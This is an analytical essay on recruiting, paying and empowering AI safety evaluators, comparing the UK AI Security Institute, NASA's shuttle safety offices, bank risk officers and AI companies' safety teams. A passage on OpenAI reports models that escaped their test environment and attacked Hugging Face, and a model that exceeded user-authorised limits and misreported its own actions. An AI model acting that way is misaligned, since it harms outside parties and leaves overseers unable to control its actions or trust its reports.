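AISI also had trouble hiring quickly. The British civil service must normally hire on merit through fair and open competition, which takes time. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that enforces this rule, that the AI specialists it wanted were used to starting a new job about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes what they worked out.

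The law allows the Commission to exempt appointments from open competition where the needs of the civil service justify it. DSIT argued that AISI had to be set up fast and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills. The Commission then tried "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people for a defined type of role without competition, provided it followed an agreed process that included technical and behavioural interviews. AISI had to report regularly on how it used the approvals. Once satisfied with the results, the Commission raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make, and it has since extended the approach to other organisations.

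These safeguards seem reasonable, since the main danger of hiring without competition is that managers will hire their friends, and a demanding technical test makes this harder. But the public can check less of this hiring than the Commission's account might suggest. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above, but only 41 people in DSIT held that senior rank in March 2026, and an evaluator with a base salary of £74,605 is almost certainly below it. The Commission also gives no figures for how many people AISI hired this way, how long the hiring took or how many of them still work there.

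An evaluator hired by exception can have less job security than her colleagues. The Commission describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period. Someone who skipped the competition to start quickly may therefore have to win one later to stay, at about the time she has learned the job and companies have become more interested in her.

Security clearance is a further obstacle for recruits from abroad. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. But the two lower levels of vetting it mentions usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. The research scientist in the older advert needed the middle level and had to be willing to undergo the highest. A Canadian new to Britain could therefore join AISI at once but be unable to work on or lead its most secret projects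 for most of a decade.

Another DSIT unit, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), which builds AI tools for civil servants, had a harder time finding staff. Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), relaying a Financial Times report, says the unit had 46 employees in June 2025, though a minister had promised 70. It spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in 2024–25, and DSIT attributed the shortfall mainly to delays in recruitment. Yet recent vacancies had reportedly attracted nearly 250 applications, and the average salary was £67,300, almost twice the civil service median. DSIT denied having trouble hiring and said that finding the best people takes time.

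If those reports are right, i.AI had plenty of applicants, and the delay came from choosing and appointing them. AISI has grown to more than 100 technical staff, and its exceptions may well have helped. But it also offered more attractive work and higher pay at the top, so the comparison can't show how much the hiring rules contributed.

### What is known about departures

In 2026 AISI advertised for a "pay and reward lead" to work on technical allowances, retention and "non-standard reward approaches", which AISI says are top priorities for its director and chief technology officer. The lead will collect evidence on market pay, model the options and put proposals to senior officials in AISI, DSIT and the rest of government. The job pays £44,620, about £20,000 less than the lowest technical salary the lead will help set.

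The advert shows that AISI's leaders are worried about keeping staff. It is weaker evidence that many are leaving, since an employer may act before that happens. The advert is for one fairly junior post, so the job will probably consist largely of preparing cases for others to approve. Only people already in the civil service or certain public bodies can apply.

One option would be to raise everyone's allowance. Suppose AISI has 100 technical staff earning an average of £105,000, and gives each of them another £20,000, at a total cost of £2 million a year. Allen estimates that a departure costs 90–200% of a year's salary, which is between £95,000 and £210,000 here. The rise would therefore have to prevent roughly 10 to 21 departures a year to pay for itself. If 15 people would otherwise leave each year, it would have to keep at least two-thirds of them. Raising pay only for the few whose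 skills are hardest to replace would be much cheaper, though their colleagues might resent it. This calculation leaves out the worst possible result of losing staff, which is that a dangerous flaw goes undetected because nobody at AISI has the skill to find it.

DSIT's turnover figures cover the whole department. In 2025–26, 12.8% of staff left the core department, down from 13.6% the year before, and 6.3% left the civil service altogether. About half the leavers therefore went to other civil service jobs. In 2024–25, 7.1% of all civil servants left the civil service.

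AISI's technical staff are less than 3% of the department's employees, so even a severe retention problem among them would barely change the department's leaving rate. If they left at a rate of 40% a year instead of 12.8%, the department's rate would rise by about three-quarters of a percentage point, roughly as much as it changed between the last two years. DSIT could resolve this by listing AISI separately in the table, but one year's figure would still be imprecise. If 15 of 100 technical staff left, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 9% to 24%.

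Permanent staff at DSIT have little reason to fear redundancy. The core department and its agencies, with an average of about 4,150 staff, made one compulsory redundancy in 2025–26 and agreed exit packages with eight other people. These figures may not include fixed-term appointments that expired. AISI's place in government, however, is less settled than it was. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes DSIT as "now scrapped", although AISI's careers page still places it in that department. A new parent department could keep the allowances unchanged, but staff would then deal with officials who had not agreed to them.

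Job listings are weak evidence of how many staff have left. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute had eight listings on its job board, and four of them, including one for research director, only invited expressions of interest. One listing can cover several posts, and a listing that only invites expressions of interest may not correspond to any post.

The AI Security Institute's leadership has changed quickly. Its director, Adam Beaumont, wrote in December 2025 that he had joined "only a few months ago" (Beaumont 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). By August 2026 he was returning to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser on AI, had replaced him. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, gave up her full-time post at the end of September. The institute listed Geoffrey Irving as its chief scientist while Beaumont was director,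 but its careers page now lists him as the former chief scientist.

Pay probably had little to do with the first two departures. Beaumont was only the interim director, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) cites Leung's personal circumstances. She remains at AISI as vice-chair, so some of her knowledge stays there. Still, junior evaluators who had persuaded the previous leaders that their work was valuable now have to persuade the new ones.

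Some staff may be leaving or taking time off for reasons that pay allowances would not fix. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews (이, 2026), cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that several AISI employees had taken leave because of mental strain. It also describes anxiety and burnout among people who study the dangers of AI. "Several" could be a normal number for an organisation of AISI's size, and department-wide sickness figures are too broad to show whether it is.

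### The American and European institutes

Staff at the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, had a much harder 2025. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. The new administration then dismissed many federal employees still on probation, including some at NIST. Federal recruits usually spend a year or two on probation, when they have much weaker protection against dismissal. An institute barely a year old is therefore far more exposed to such cuts than a laboratory where most people have served for a decade.

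In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. Evaluators who already tested models for those dangers could continue much as before, but those who had joined to study wider social harms could lose that work even if they kept their grade and salary. Lee and Mitchell's model associates this kind of shock with sudden resignations.

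The ordinary federal salary scale also has a ceiling, a little under $200,000 in 2026. The government has special pay schemes for some experts, but managers need permission to use them. The federal ceiling is no lower than AISI's in cash terms, but the companies competing for American evaluators are mostly nearby and pay American salaries.

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on the most capable AI models, recruited its first technology specialists in 2024 as contract agents, who are not permanent officials. EU staff rules limit this kind of contract at the Commission to six years in total, so the office will lose anyone who reaches the limit unless they can move to another kind of post. The limit affects more people when fewer leave for other reasons. If 10% of a group of recruits leave each year, 53% will reach it, compared with 18% if 25%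 leave each year.

The contract also has advantages. EU salaries are exempt from national income tax, though staff pay a tax to the EU, and people recruited from another country usually receive an extra 16% of their basic salary. Six years is also a long time in AI, and an evaluator at the EU AI Office knows years in advance when her job may end, while her American counterparts had no such notice.

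### The gap with company pay

In 2025, OpenAI paid software engineers from about $238,000 to $1.34 million a year, and Meta paid them from $212,000 to $3.7 million, according to figures from the salary-tracking website Levels reported by Fudzilla. At $1.33 to the pound, OpenAI's lowest figure is about £179,000, which is more than the top of AISI's pay scale and about two and a half times the bottom.

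These engineers mostly build products, and the figures are for the American market, where pay is higher than in London. The highest figures also depend on shares that may fall in value. OpenAI's head of preparedness does work closer to AISI's, and is responsible for evaluating whether the company's models have dangerous abilities. OpenAI advertised that job in December 2025 for $555,000 plus shares. At the same exchange rate, the salary alone is about £417,000, nearly three times AISI's Level 7 and more than twice what the permanent secretary of DSIT earns. It is a leadership post, so an ordinary evaluator at OpenAI probably earns less.

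Tax narrows the pay gap for people who stay in Britain. Income tax and national insurance together take 47% of each extra pound above £125,140. An evaluator who moved from a £145,000 government job to a £250,000 company job would keep about £56,000 of the £105,000 increase. She would also give up an employer pension contribution of more than £21,000 a year, though the company would offer its own pension and perhaps shares. The difference is still large enough to change what sort of home she can afford in London.

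### Whether the mission makes up for it

AISI competes with companies mainly by offering things they can't. It advertises direct influence on how governments deal with AI, access to several companies' models before release, plenty of computing power, and research without pressure from a product team. Staff can publish, and they get five days a year for learning. This would appeal particularly to an evaluator whose company has overridden her findings to meet a launch date.

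In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries. As evidence, they link to the Civil Service Commission's article, which explains how AISI hired people but gives no numbers.

AISI's growth is better evidence. More than 100 technical people have accepted its terms, and some of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where they could presumably have earned more. But it isn't clear how many of the others have given up higher pay. AISI says its technical staff come from universities and non-profits as well as industry. A junior university researcher on £45,000 would more than double her salary by joining at Level 5. She would be giving up money for the mission only if a company later offered her more and she stayed.

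People who have accepted lower pay once may not accept it indefinitely. Let *w* be an evaluator's pay at the institute, *c* the best offer she could get from a company, and *m* the amount of money a year that the mission, the access and the freedom are worth to her. She stays as long as

*m* > *c* − *w*.

Suppose *w* is £145,000, *c* is £180,000 and *m* is £50,000. The gap between *c* and *w* is £35,000, which is less than *m*, so she stays. If her outside offers improve by 10% a year while her pay stands still, the gap grows to £53,000 after one year and about £95,000 after three. She would leave after the first year, when the gap exceeds *m*, even though she is as committed to public service as before. The job itself is likely to improve her outside offers, because few people have tested unreleased models from several rival companies.

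The model is too simple in at least one respect, because people don't usually recalculate the value of their job every year. Hom and colleagues found that ties to coworkers and the wish not to lose a respected position keep many people in their jobs. Pay is also a weak predictor of leaving in most jobs, though few workers are offered several times their salary. An institute could probably lose a fair number of staff motivated by pay and still keep a core who would not work for an AI company at any salary.

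The size of that core is unknown. AISI was founded in November 2023, so hardly anyone there could have served much more than three years even if nobody had left, and rapid hiring pulls the average tenure well below that. Its careers page carries endorsements from Irving and from Yarin Gal, a former research director, both of whom have since left the posts they praised. This is consistent with the mission attracting distinguished researchers for a few years at a time. A useful test would be to record the job offers staff receive, which ones they turn down and where leavers go. The new pay and reward lead is well placed to start this.

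AISI doesn't fully control the early access to unreleased models that it offers staff in place of higher pay. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its access, which depends on the companies' goodwill, has been under threat. If the companies stopped providing it, an evaluator who had accepted a lower salary to test unreleased models would have to join one of the companies to continue.

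## Reporting lines and the authority of safety staff

An evaluator who joins an AI company to work on its unreleased models also enters a reporting line, the chain of managers who set her work, budget, appraisal and pay. In a product group, one manager may control all of these and also be responsible for the launch date. An evaluator who asks for two more weeks of testing is then asking the person who appraises her to miss a target. Even an honest manager may resent this, because the delay goes on his record immediately, and nobody will know if the extra testing prevented an accident.

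Suppose an evaluator suspects a flaw and thinks it is real with probability *p*. Reporting it would delay the launch and cost her *d* in future pay. If she keeps quiet about a real flaw, there is a probability *q* that it comes to light and colleagues trace it back to her, which would cost her *L*. If she thinks only of her career, she reports the flaw when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *d*.

If *L* is £60,000, *q* is 20% and *d* is £5,000, she reports only flaws that she thinks are at least 42% likely to be real. Under a manager with no stake in the launch, *d* might be £1,000, and her threshold would fall to 8%. High turnover makes silence safer, because if she expects to leave before most flaws surface and *q* is therefore 10%, her threshold under the launch manager rises to 83%. Few evaluators think only of their careers, so real thresholds are probably lower, but a manager who loses from a delay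 will still raise them for anyone who gives her career some weight.

### Separate, embedded and mixed teams

A company can put its safety staff in their own department or inside research teams. It can also mix the two, so that an evaluator works beside researchers every day but a head of safety decides her pay and promotion.

| | Who appraises the evaluator | Advantage | Career risk |
|---|---|---|---|
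| Separate department | Head of safety | She can object to a launch without crossing her own boss | The company can abolish the whole department at once |
| Inside research teams | Research lead | She hears about designs early and shares the builders' ladder | Her appraisal depends on someone with launch targets |
| Mixed | Head of safety, with advice from the research lead | She hears about designs early and has some protection | Two bosses want different things, and the one who appraises her sees less of her work |

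A separate safety department has its own senior posts, which helps specialists who would lose to model builders in an open competition for promotion. But they cannot rise far if the head of safety is junior to the people who run research. The department may also not see a model until it is nearly finished, when objections are hard to act on.

An embedded evaluator is less exposed to a sudden closure, but she can gradually lose her specialty. A research lead who is short of engineers may borrow her for a month and then for a quarter. The company will record no departure, and she may welcome the change if it improves her chances of promotion.

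A safety department's source of funding matters as much as its place in the organisation chart. If the department has to sell its hours to the projects it checks, project managers can shrink it by buying fewer hours. This happened at NASA, which is the best-documented case because two commissions investigated the agency after fatal accidents 17 years apart.

### NASA's silent safety programme

In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a booster rocket joint, letting hot gas escape. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". The commissioners had realised that, in many hours of testimony, no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to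 invite a safety engineer to the teleconference held the evening before to discuss the launch.

The reporting lines help to explain this. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to supervisors responsible for getting shuttles ready to fly. The chief engineer at NASA headquarters was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%.

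The increase in O-ring problems was detectable from the flight record. In the first nine flights, engineers had found one case of damage or leakage at the joints in question. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, *Challenger*'s last, more than half of the missions had such a problem. If the chance had stayed at one in nine per flight, the probability of nine or more cases in 16 flights would have been about 1 in 70,000. The safety staff did no such analysis. Marshall's quality director told the Commission that once someone assembled the data, it "just jumps off the page at you".

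NASA had also been cutting safety jobs. It declared the shuttle operational after the test flights, and several safety offices then lost staff or were reorganised, apparently because managers expected routine flights to need less checking. Marshall's safety workforce shrank while the number of flights grew. A crew safety panel that had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 effectively disappeared around the time its chairman retired. NASA merged it with another group that took over neither its members nor its functions.

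The Commission concluded that an effective safety organisation might have prevented the accident. That seems reasonable, though the commissioners knew which seal had failed and could see its importance more easily than an engineer tracking hundreds of other parts. Making safety staff independent would not have been enough on its own. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center submitted the change that stopped many reports of flight-safety problems from reaching the shuttle's programme managers. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system.

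### Programmes that bought their own safety

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA and no dependence on the programmes. NASA set up a safety office in July 1986 but did not give its head direct authority, and safety staff still relied on programmes and field centres for funding. In 1990, Congress's auditors concluded that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. They noted that safety offices at the centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check, but NASA did not centralise the funding.

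In February 2003 a second shuttle, *Columbia*, broke up during re-entry, killing its seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how shuttle managers "bought" safety services from the centres, with a programme's budget affecting how much it could buy. The programmes therefore paid the experts who oversaw them. The shuttle programme manager, who was responsible for overall shuttle safety, had a safety staff of one.

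A division chief at Johnson held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. He advised the programme manager on safety and also organised the review that told headquarters whether the programme had dealt with safety properly, so he had to independently assess his own work. The Board complained that nobody was in a position to catch his mistakes, though it did not accuse him of dishonesty.

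The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also wrote that NASA had eliminated safety posts and that careers in safety had lost prestige. The board had exceptional access to the agency, but it didn't compare safety engineers' promotion or departure rates with those of other staff. Its judgement is therefore stronger evidence that safety staff lacked influence than that the reporting lines drove them out.

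One loss of specialists has a more direct link to the *Columbia* mission. Boeing engineers in California had been responsible for a computer model that estimated damage from debris. Boeing moved the work to Houston, and in October 2002 the shuttle programme predicted that such moves would increase the risk to flights through 2003, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. *Columbia*'s last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from their predecessors. They applied the model to a piece of foam 400 times larger than the objects it was designed for. Neither they nor their managers asked the California team for help, and no safety specialist stepped in. A better analysis would have given NASA's managers a better reason to look for damage, though it might not have saved the crew.

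The Board compared NASA with organisations that had kept technical authority away from people responsible for cost and schedule. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves at least eight years, long enough to see the results of his decisions, and staff record the reason for every technical requirement, so less knowledge is lost when an engineer leaves. The Navy also makes the engineers who own the technical requirements responsible for safety, which is closer to the mixed form than to a separate safety department.

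Another comparison was with the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches it had verified failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial launches. The difference is large, but the two groups may have used different rockets, and the Air Force could afford more preparation. The Navy's record has the same weakness, since the Navy also had stable funding, strict training and a technology that changed slowly.

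### What became of the technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported in *Flight International*. A later NASA review of the lessons for the rest of the agency also discussed safety and engineering staff's lack of authority and independence, in its chapter *Organizational Structure*.

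NASA introduced technical authority in early 2005 under its chief engineer, who gave named specialists, called technical warrant holders, the power to approve or reject technical decisions in their fields. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator that April, disliked having a chain of approvers outside the ordinary engineering organisation. Over the next two years NASA moved the authority into the field centres' engineering and safety departments. Programme managers still run the work, but the specialists who hold technical authority are funded from outside the programme and can take a disagreement up through the centre and headquarters to the administrator. NASA kept this arrangement in its 2021 rules for space projects, which recognise separate authorities for engineering, safety and crew health.

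NASA thus moved from a separate chain to a mixed structure. An engineer can now work on a programme every day without its manager controlling her salary. She also stays in a large engineering department, with colleagues to learn from and posts she can be promoted to, which a small group of warrant holders could hardly have offered.

Before the shuttle launch of July 2006, the second after the *Columbia* accident, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against flying because foam could still come off part of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They put their objections on record but did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. The flight succeeded. Objecting clearly did not end either man's career. O'Connor kept his post until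 2011, and Scolese later rose to associate administrator and briefly ran the agency. But two senior officials are too few to show that objecting became safe for ordinary engineers.

The shuttle flew 22 times after *Columbia* without losing a crew. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it had a 68% chance of flying 22 times without a loss. The later record is therefore weak evidence that the new authority made flights safer, especially as NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit.

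### Chief risk officers in banks

Banks allow a better statistical test, because there are many of them and their losses are public. A bank's chief risk officer judges whether its loans and trades could ruin it and, like a head of safety, may have to stop colleagues from doing something profitable. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) studied more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) from 1995 to 2010.

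Ellul and Yerramilli used company filings to measure a risk officer's standing. They recorded whether the bank had a chief risk officer, and whether that person was an executive officer and among the five best-paid executives. They also divided the risk officer's total pay by the chief executive's. A risk officer on $2 million under a chief executive on $10 million would score 0.2. American companies disclose pay only for their top executives, so the researchers had to approximate the ratio for lower-paid risk officers. They then added information about the board's risk committee, such as how often it met, and combined everything into one index, weighted to capture as much as possible of the variation the measures shared.

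Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it. They also had lower "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 days). Over the whole period, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer's rank would be a result of its caution. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between banks. But a new chief executive might still promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same year, and this method wouldn't separate the two changes. They also couldn't tell whether the officer's rank, his pay or the board committee mattered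 most, and they didn't examine whether risk staff stayed longer in banks where their chief had more standing.

Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) looked at the reporting line itself in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profitability in the crisis than banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Their result has the same problem of cause and effect, but it suggests looking at whom a head of safety reports to as well as their title.

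AI companies could not copy the index unchanged. Pay ratios mean little where founders hold most of their wealth in shares, and no AI company has share prices and loan losses going back 16 years. But an outsider can check whether the head of safety is an executive and has a direct line to the board.

### OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work more often, and more publicly, than its main rivals. Its head of trust and safety left in July 2023, and the company gave up looking for a successor. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) reported that three teams took over the work. Safety Systems worked on the safe use of current models, Superalignment on controlling systems more capable than people, and Preparedness on testing models for dangerous abilities.

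OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team first, in May 2024. One of the team's departing leaders complained that products had come before safety, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. In mid-2023 the company had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July, spread over four years. The team actually got 1–2%, mostly on the oldest hardware, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew, a technology newsletter. The two figures may be shares of different totals, since the promised amount would have become a smaller share as OpenAI's computing power grew. But the total would have had to grow at least tenfold in ten months to turn 20% into 2%, which is hard to believe. Having the chief scientist as a boss had not been enough to get the team the computing power it was promised.

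OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for AI that could match people at most work. OpenAI closed the team in October 2024, when its leader resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's economic research went to the new chief economist, but that the departing leader did not specify where the other staff would go. One member who had been at OpenAI for more than three years left soon afterwards and gave the closure as one of her reasons.

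In April 2025 Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, reported that OpenAI's head of Preparedness had stepped down. A company spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, for two months and was in effect running all safety governance work. A former employee told the newsletter that procedures had been so compartmentalised that staff couldn't tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

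In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a team meant to keep its systems trustworthy and in line with human values. The company gave the members other roles and made their leader "chief futurist" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The former team leader announced in July that he was leaving.

That same month, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained in a memo that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. He had joined as an analyst in 2021 and taken charge in 2024, so a safety specialist could rise quickly at OpenAI. His interim successor, Saachi Jain, reported to Glaese.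 According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the reorganization was the second time in under two years that the company had put safety under a research lead.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

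In both accounts, different people now lead the work on different dangers, but they differ on whether those people still form a team. Nobody seems to have lost a job, but evaluators may have one fewer senior post to aim for. Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026) reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who got the $555,000 job of head of preparedness, had led the team only since February and was due to take on a different focus.

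These changes would hardly show in OpenAI's attrition rate, because the company moved many of the staff to other work, but they are still hard on the people involved. An evaluator who joined in 2023 may have had to explain her work to several new bosses, each time risking the loss of credit for problems she had helped to prevent. Leaders also left around the same time, and it is often unclear whether a leader's departure led to a team's closure or resulted from it. Gizmodo, in a sceptical article about Heidecke's exit, conceded that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to launch products faster. Its more generous explanation was that a young industry is still working out where in the process safety checks belong.

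### The case for putting safety inside research

Chen told Zeff that safety staff should be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. This is a good argument, because many of a model's behaviors come from its training, and a department that sees the model only at the end can do little except add filters or ask for a delay. The responsible-AI staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed also got their best results when product teams consulted them early. Safety researchers who share a department with other researchers may also have more prestige and more room for promotion.

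OpenAI's actions in the months after the July change give the argument some support. That month, OpenAI models under test had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also describes a new alignment test that a model has to pass before staff can use it internally. Checks this early need the cooperation of the people who run training, which is easier to get if safety and research have the same boss.

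A clearer test came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Jain said that it "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*), the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the limits users had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. The decision had a commercial cost, because the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

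So a head of safety who reports to a research executive can be on the winning side of an argument about a flagship model. In July, by contrast, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the week of the reorganisation, although by its own account the model showed worrying kinds of misbehaviour that earlier models had not.

But the Hugging Face attack happened between those two decisions, and it would have made almost any company more careful, however its safety staff reported. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another such incident could have been very expensive. Suppose an effective integrated structure would stop a model like GPT-6.1 Astra 90% of the time, and an ineffective one 50% of the time because the company was already nervous. Someone who thought the two equally likely should be 64% confident that the structure is effective after seeing the model stopped. That is a modest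 gain, and one well-publicised case is a poor guide to less visible ones, such as a test that a research lead cut short.

It also isn't known who first proposed shelving the model, whether anyone senior resisted, or what Glaese would have done if she and Jain had disagreed. The real test of the structure is a case where the head of safety wants to stop a launch and the head of research doesn't. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it.

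The episode may have helped Jain's career. A blocked launch usually leaves a specialist with little to show a promotion committee, but OpenAI let her explain this one to the press. An evaluator several grades below her, whose test first revealed the problem, would benefit only if somebody recorded that the test was hers.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives formal authority over safety to a named official. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the October 2024 version, a "responsible scaling officer" approves decisions to train or release models, makes sure the policy has enough resources, and tells the board about serious breaches. The officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. The company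 has since revised the policy.

Someone in Kaplan's position doesn't need a promotion and would be hard to dismiss, so it is easier for him to say no than it is for a career evaluator. But he is also responsible for research and has a large financial stake in the company, and the Columbia board wanted to keep such conflicts out of NASA's technical authority. The staff who supply his evidence are spread around the company. In job adverts in 2025, for example, Anthropic placed its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, in the policy organisation rather than in research. Members of that team were therefore less likely to report to someone responsible for launching a model.

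According to Google DeepMind's 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, the development team runs its own evaluations to improve a model, while a group outside that team runs "assurance evaluations" to inform release decisions. This group keeps its test questions secret from the developers and gives them only general findings, so that they can't train the model to pass. One company council, led by the chief operating officer and the head of responsibility, reviews projects, and another, led by co-founder Shane Legg, advises on the risks of very capable AI.

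This company comes closest of the three to a mixed form. Its developers can fix problems early, and people outside their team still check the result. But those testers do the repetitive work that earns little prestige, and their tests are hard to publish because they must stay secret to be useful.

The formal structure doesn't determine how cautious a company is. OpenAI had just put safety under research when it announced its pause in training in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The companies' published policies mostly cover who approves a model. They give little detail on who writes an evaluator's appraisal or can move her to other work, so a candidate for one of these jobs would have to ask at the interview.

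## Careers and job cuts in weapons testing

American weapons testers have some legal protection that AI evaluators lack. Officers who run a weapon's final trials work for a test organisation outside the programme buying the weapon. Since 1983, a civilian office has also checked these trials and reported on them to Congress. Two other laws are meant to stop the armed forces from passing over officers for promotion because they left the usual path to command. Despite these protections, the civilian office lost most of its posts in 2025.

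### Who tests a weapon

In developmental testing, engineers check that a system is safe and does what the contract requires. In operational testing, which comes afterwards, ordinary crews use it in realistic conditions. The Air Force has traditionally kept these two phases apart, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force by a committee of outside experts. An aircraft that fails its operational test goes back to developmental testing.

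Each military service has an operational test agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. The agency's commander reports to the service's leaders, not to the manager of the weapon programme, so testers can report a failure without angering the person who appraises them. But the service's leaders often want the weapon too, and they decide the commander's next job.

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is separate from the military services. Congress created it after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests. Its director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress. The office's "action officers" each monitor a set of programmes, review the services' test plans and write a separate assessment of the results.

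A major weapon can't go into full production until it has been through operational testing and the director of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office has reported on it, but the Pentagon can go ahead even if the report is bad. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* slightly overstates the office's power by describing its signoff as a legal condition for full production. The director's main power is over the test plan, which the office must approve. As at Britain's AI Security Institute, the influence of the director's report depends on how competent its readers think the staff are.

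### A test officer's career

Many officers in an operational test agency are there temporarily. They are typically pilots or tank officers in their thirties who come from an operational unit, spend two or three years testing, and go back. They know how troops use equipment, which a career tester may have forgotten, but they usually know much less about designing trials or analysing results. If that takes a year to learn and tours last two and a half years, only 60% of test officers will have learned it at any given time. The agencies therefore depend on civilians for continuity.

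A tour in weapons testing can come at a bad time for an officer's career. While he is planning missile firings, other officers his age are running operations for a battalion or a squadron, and promotion boards look for that experience. The boards consist of more senior officers, most of whom rose through command. They have a few minutes for each file, and a successful command will probably impress them more than a test report whose main result was that the service bought fewer of a weapon.

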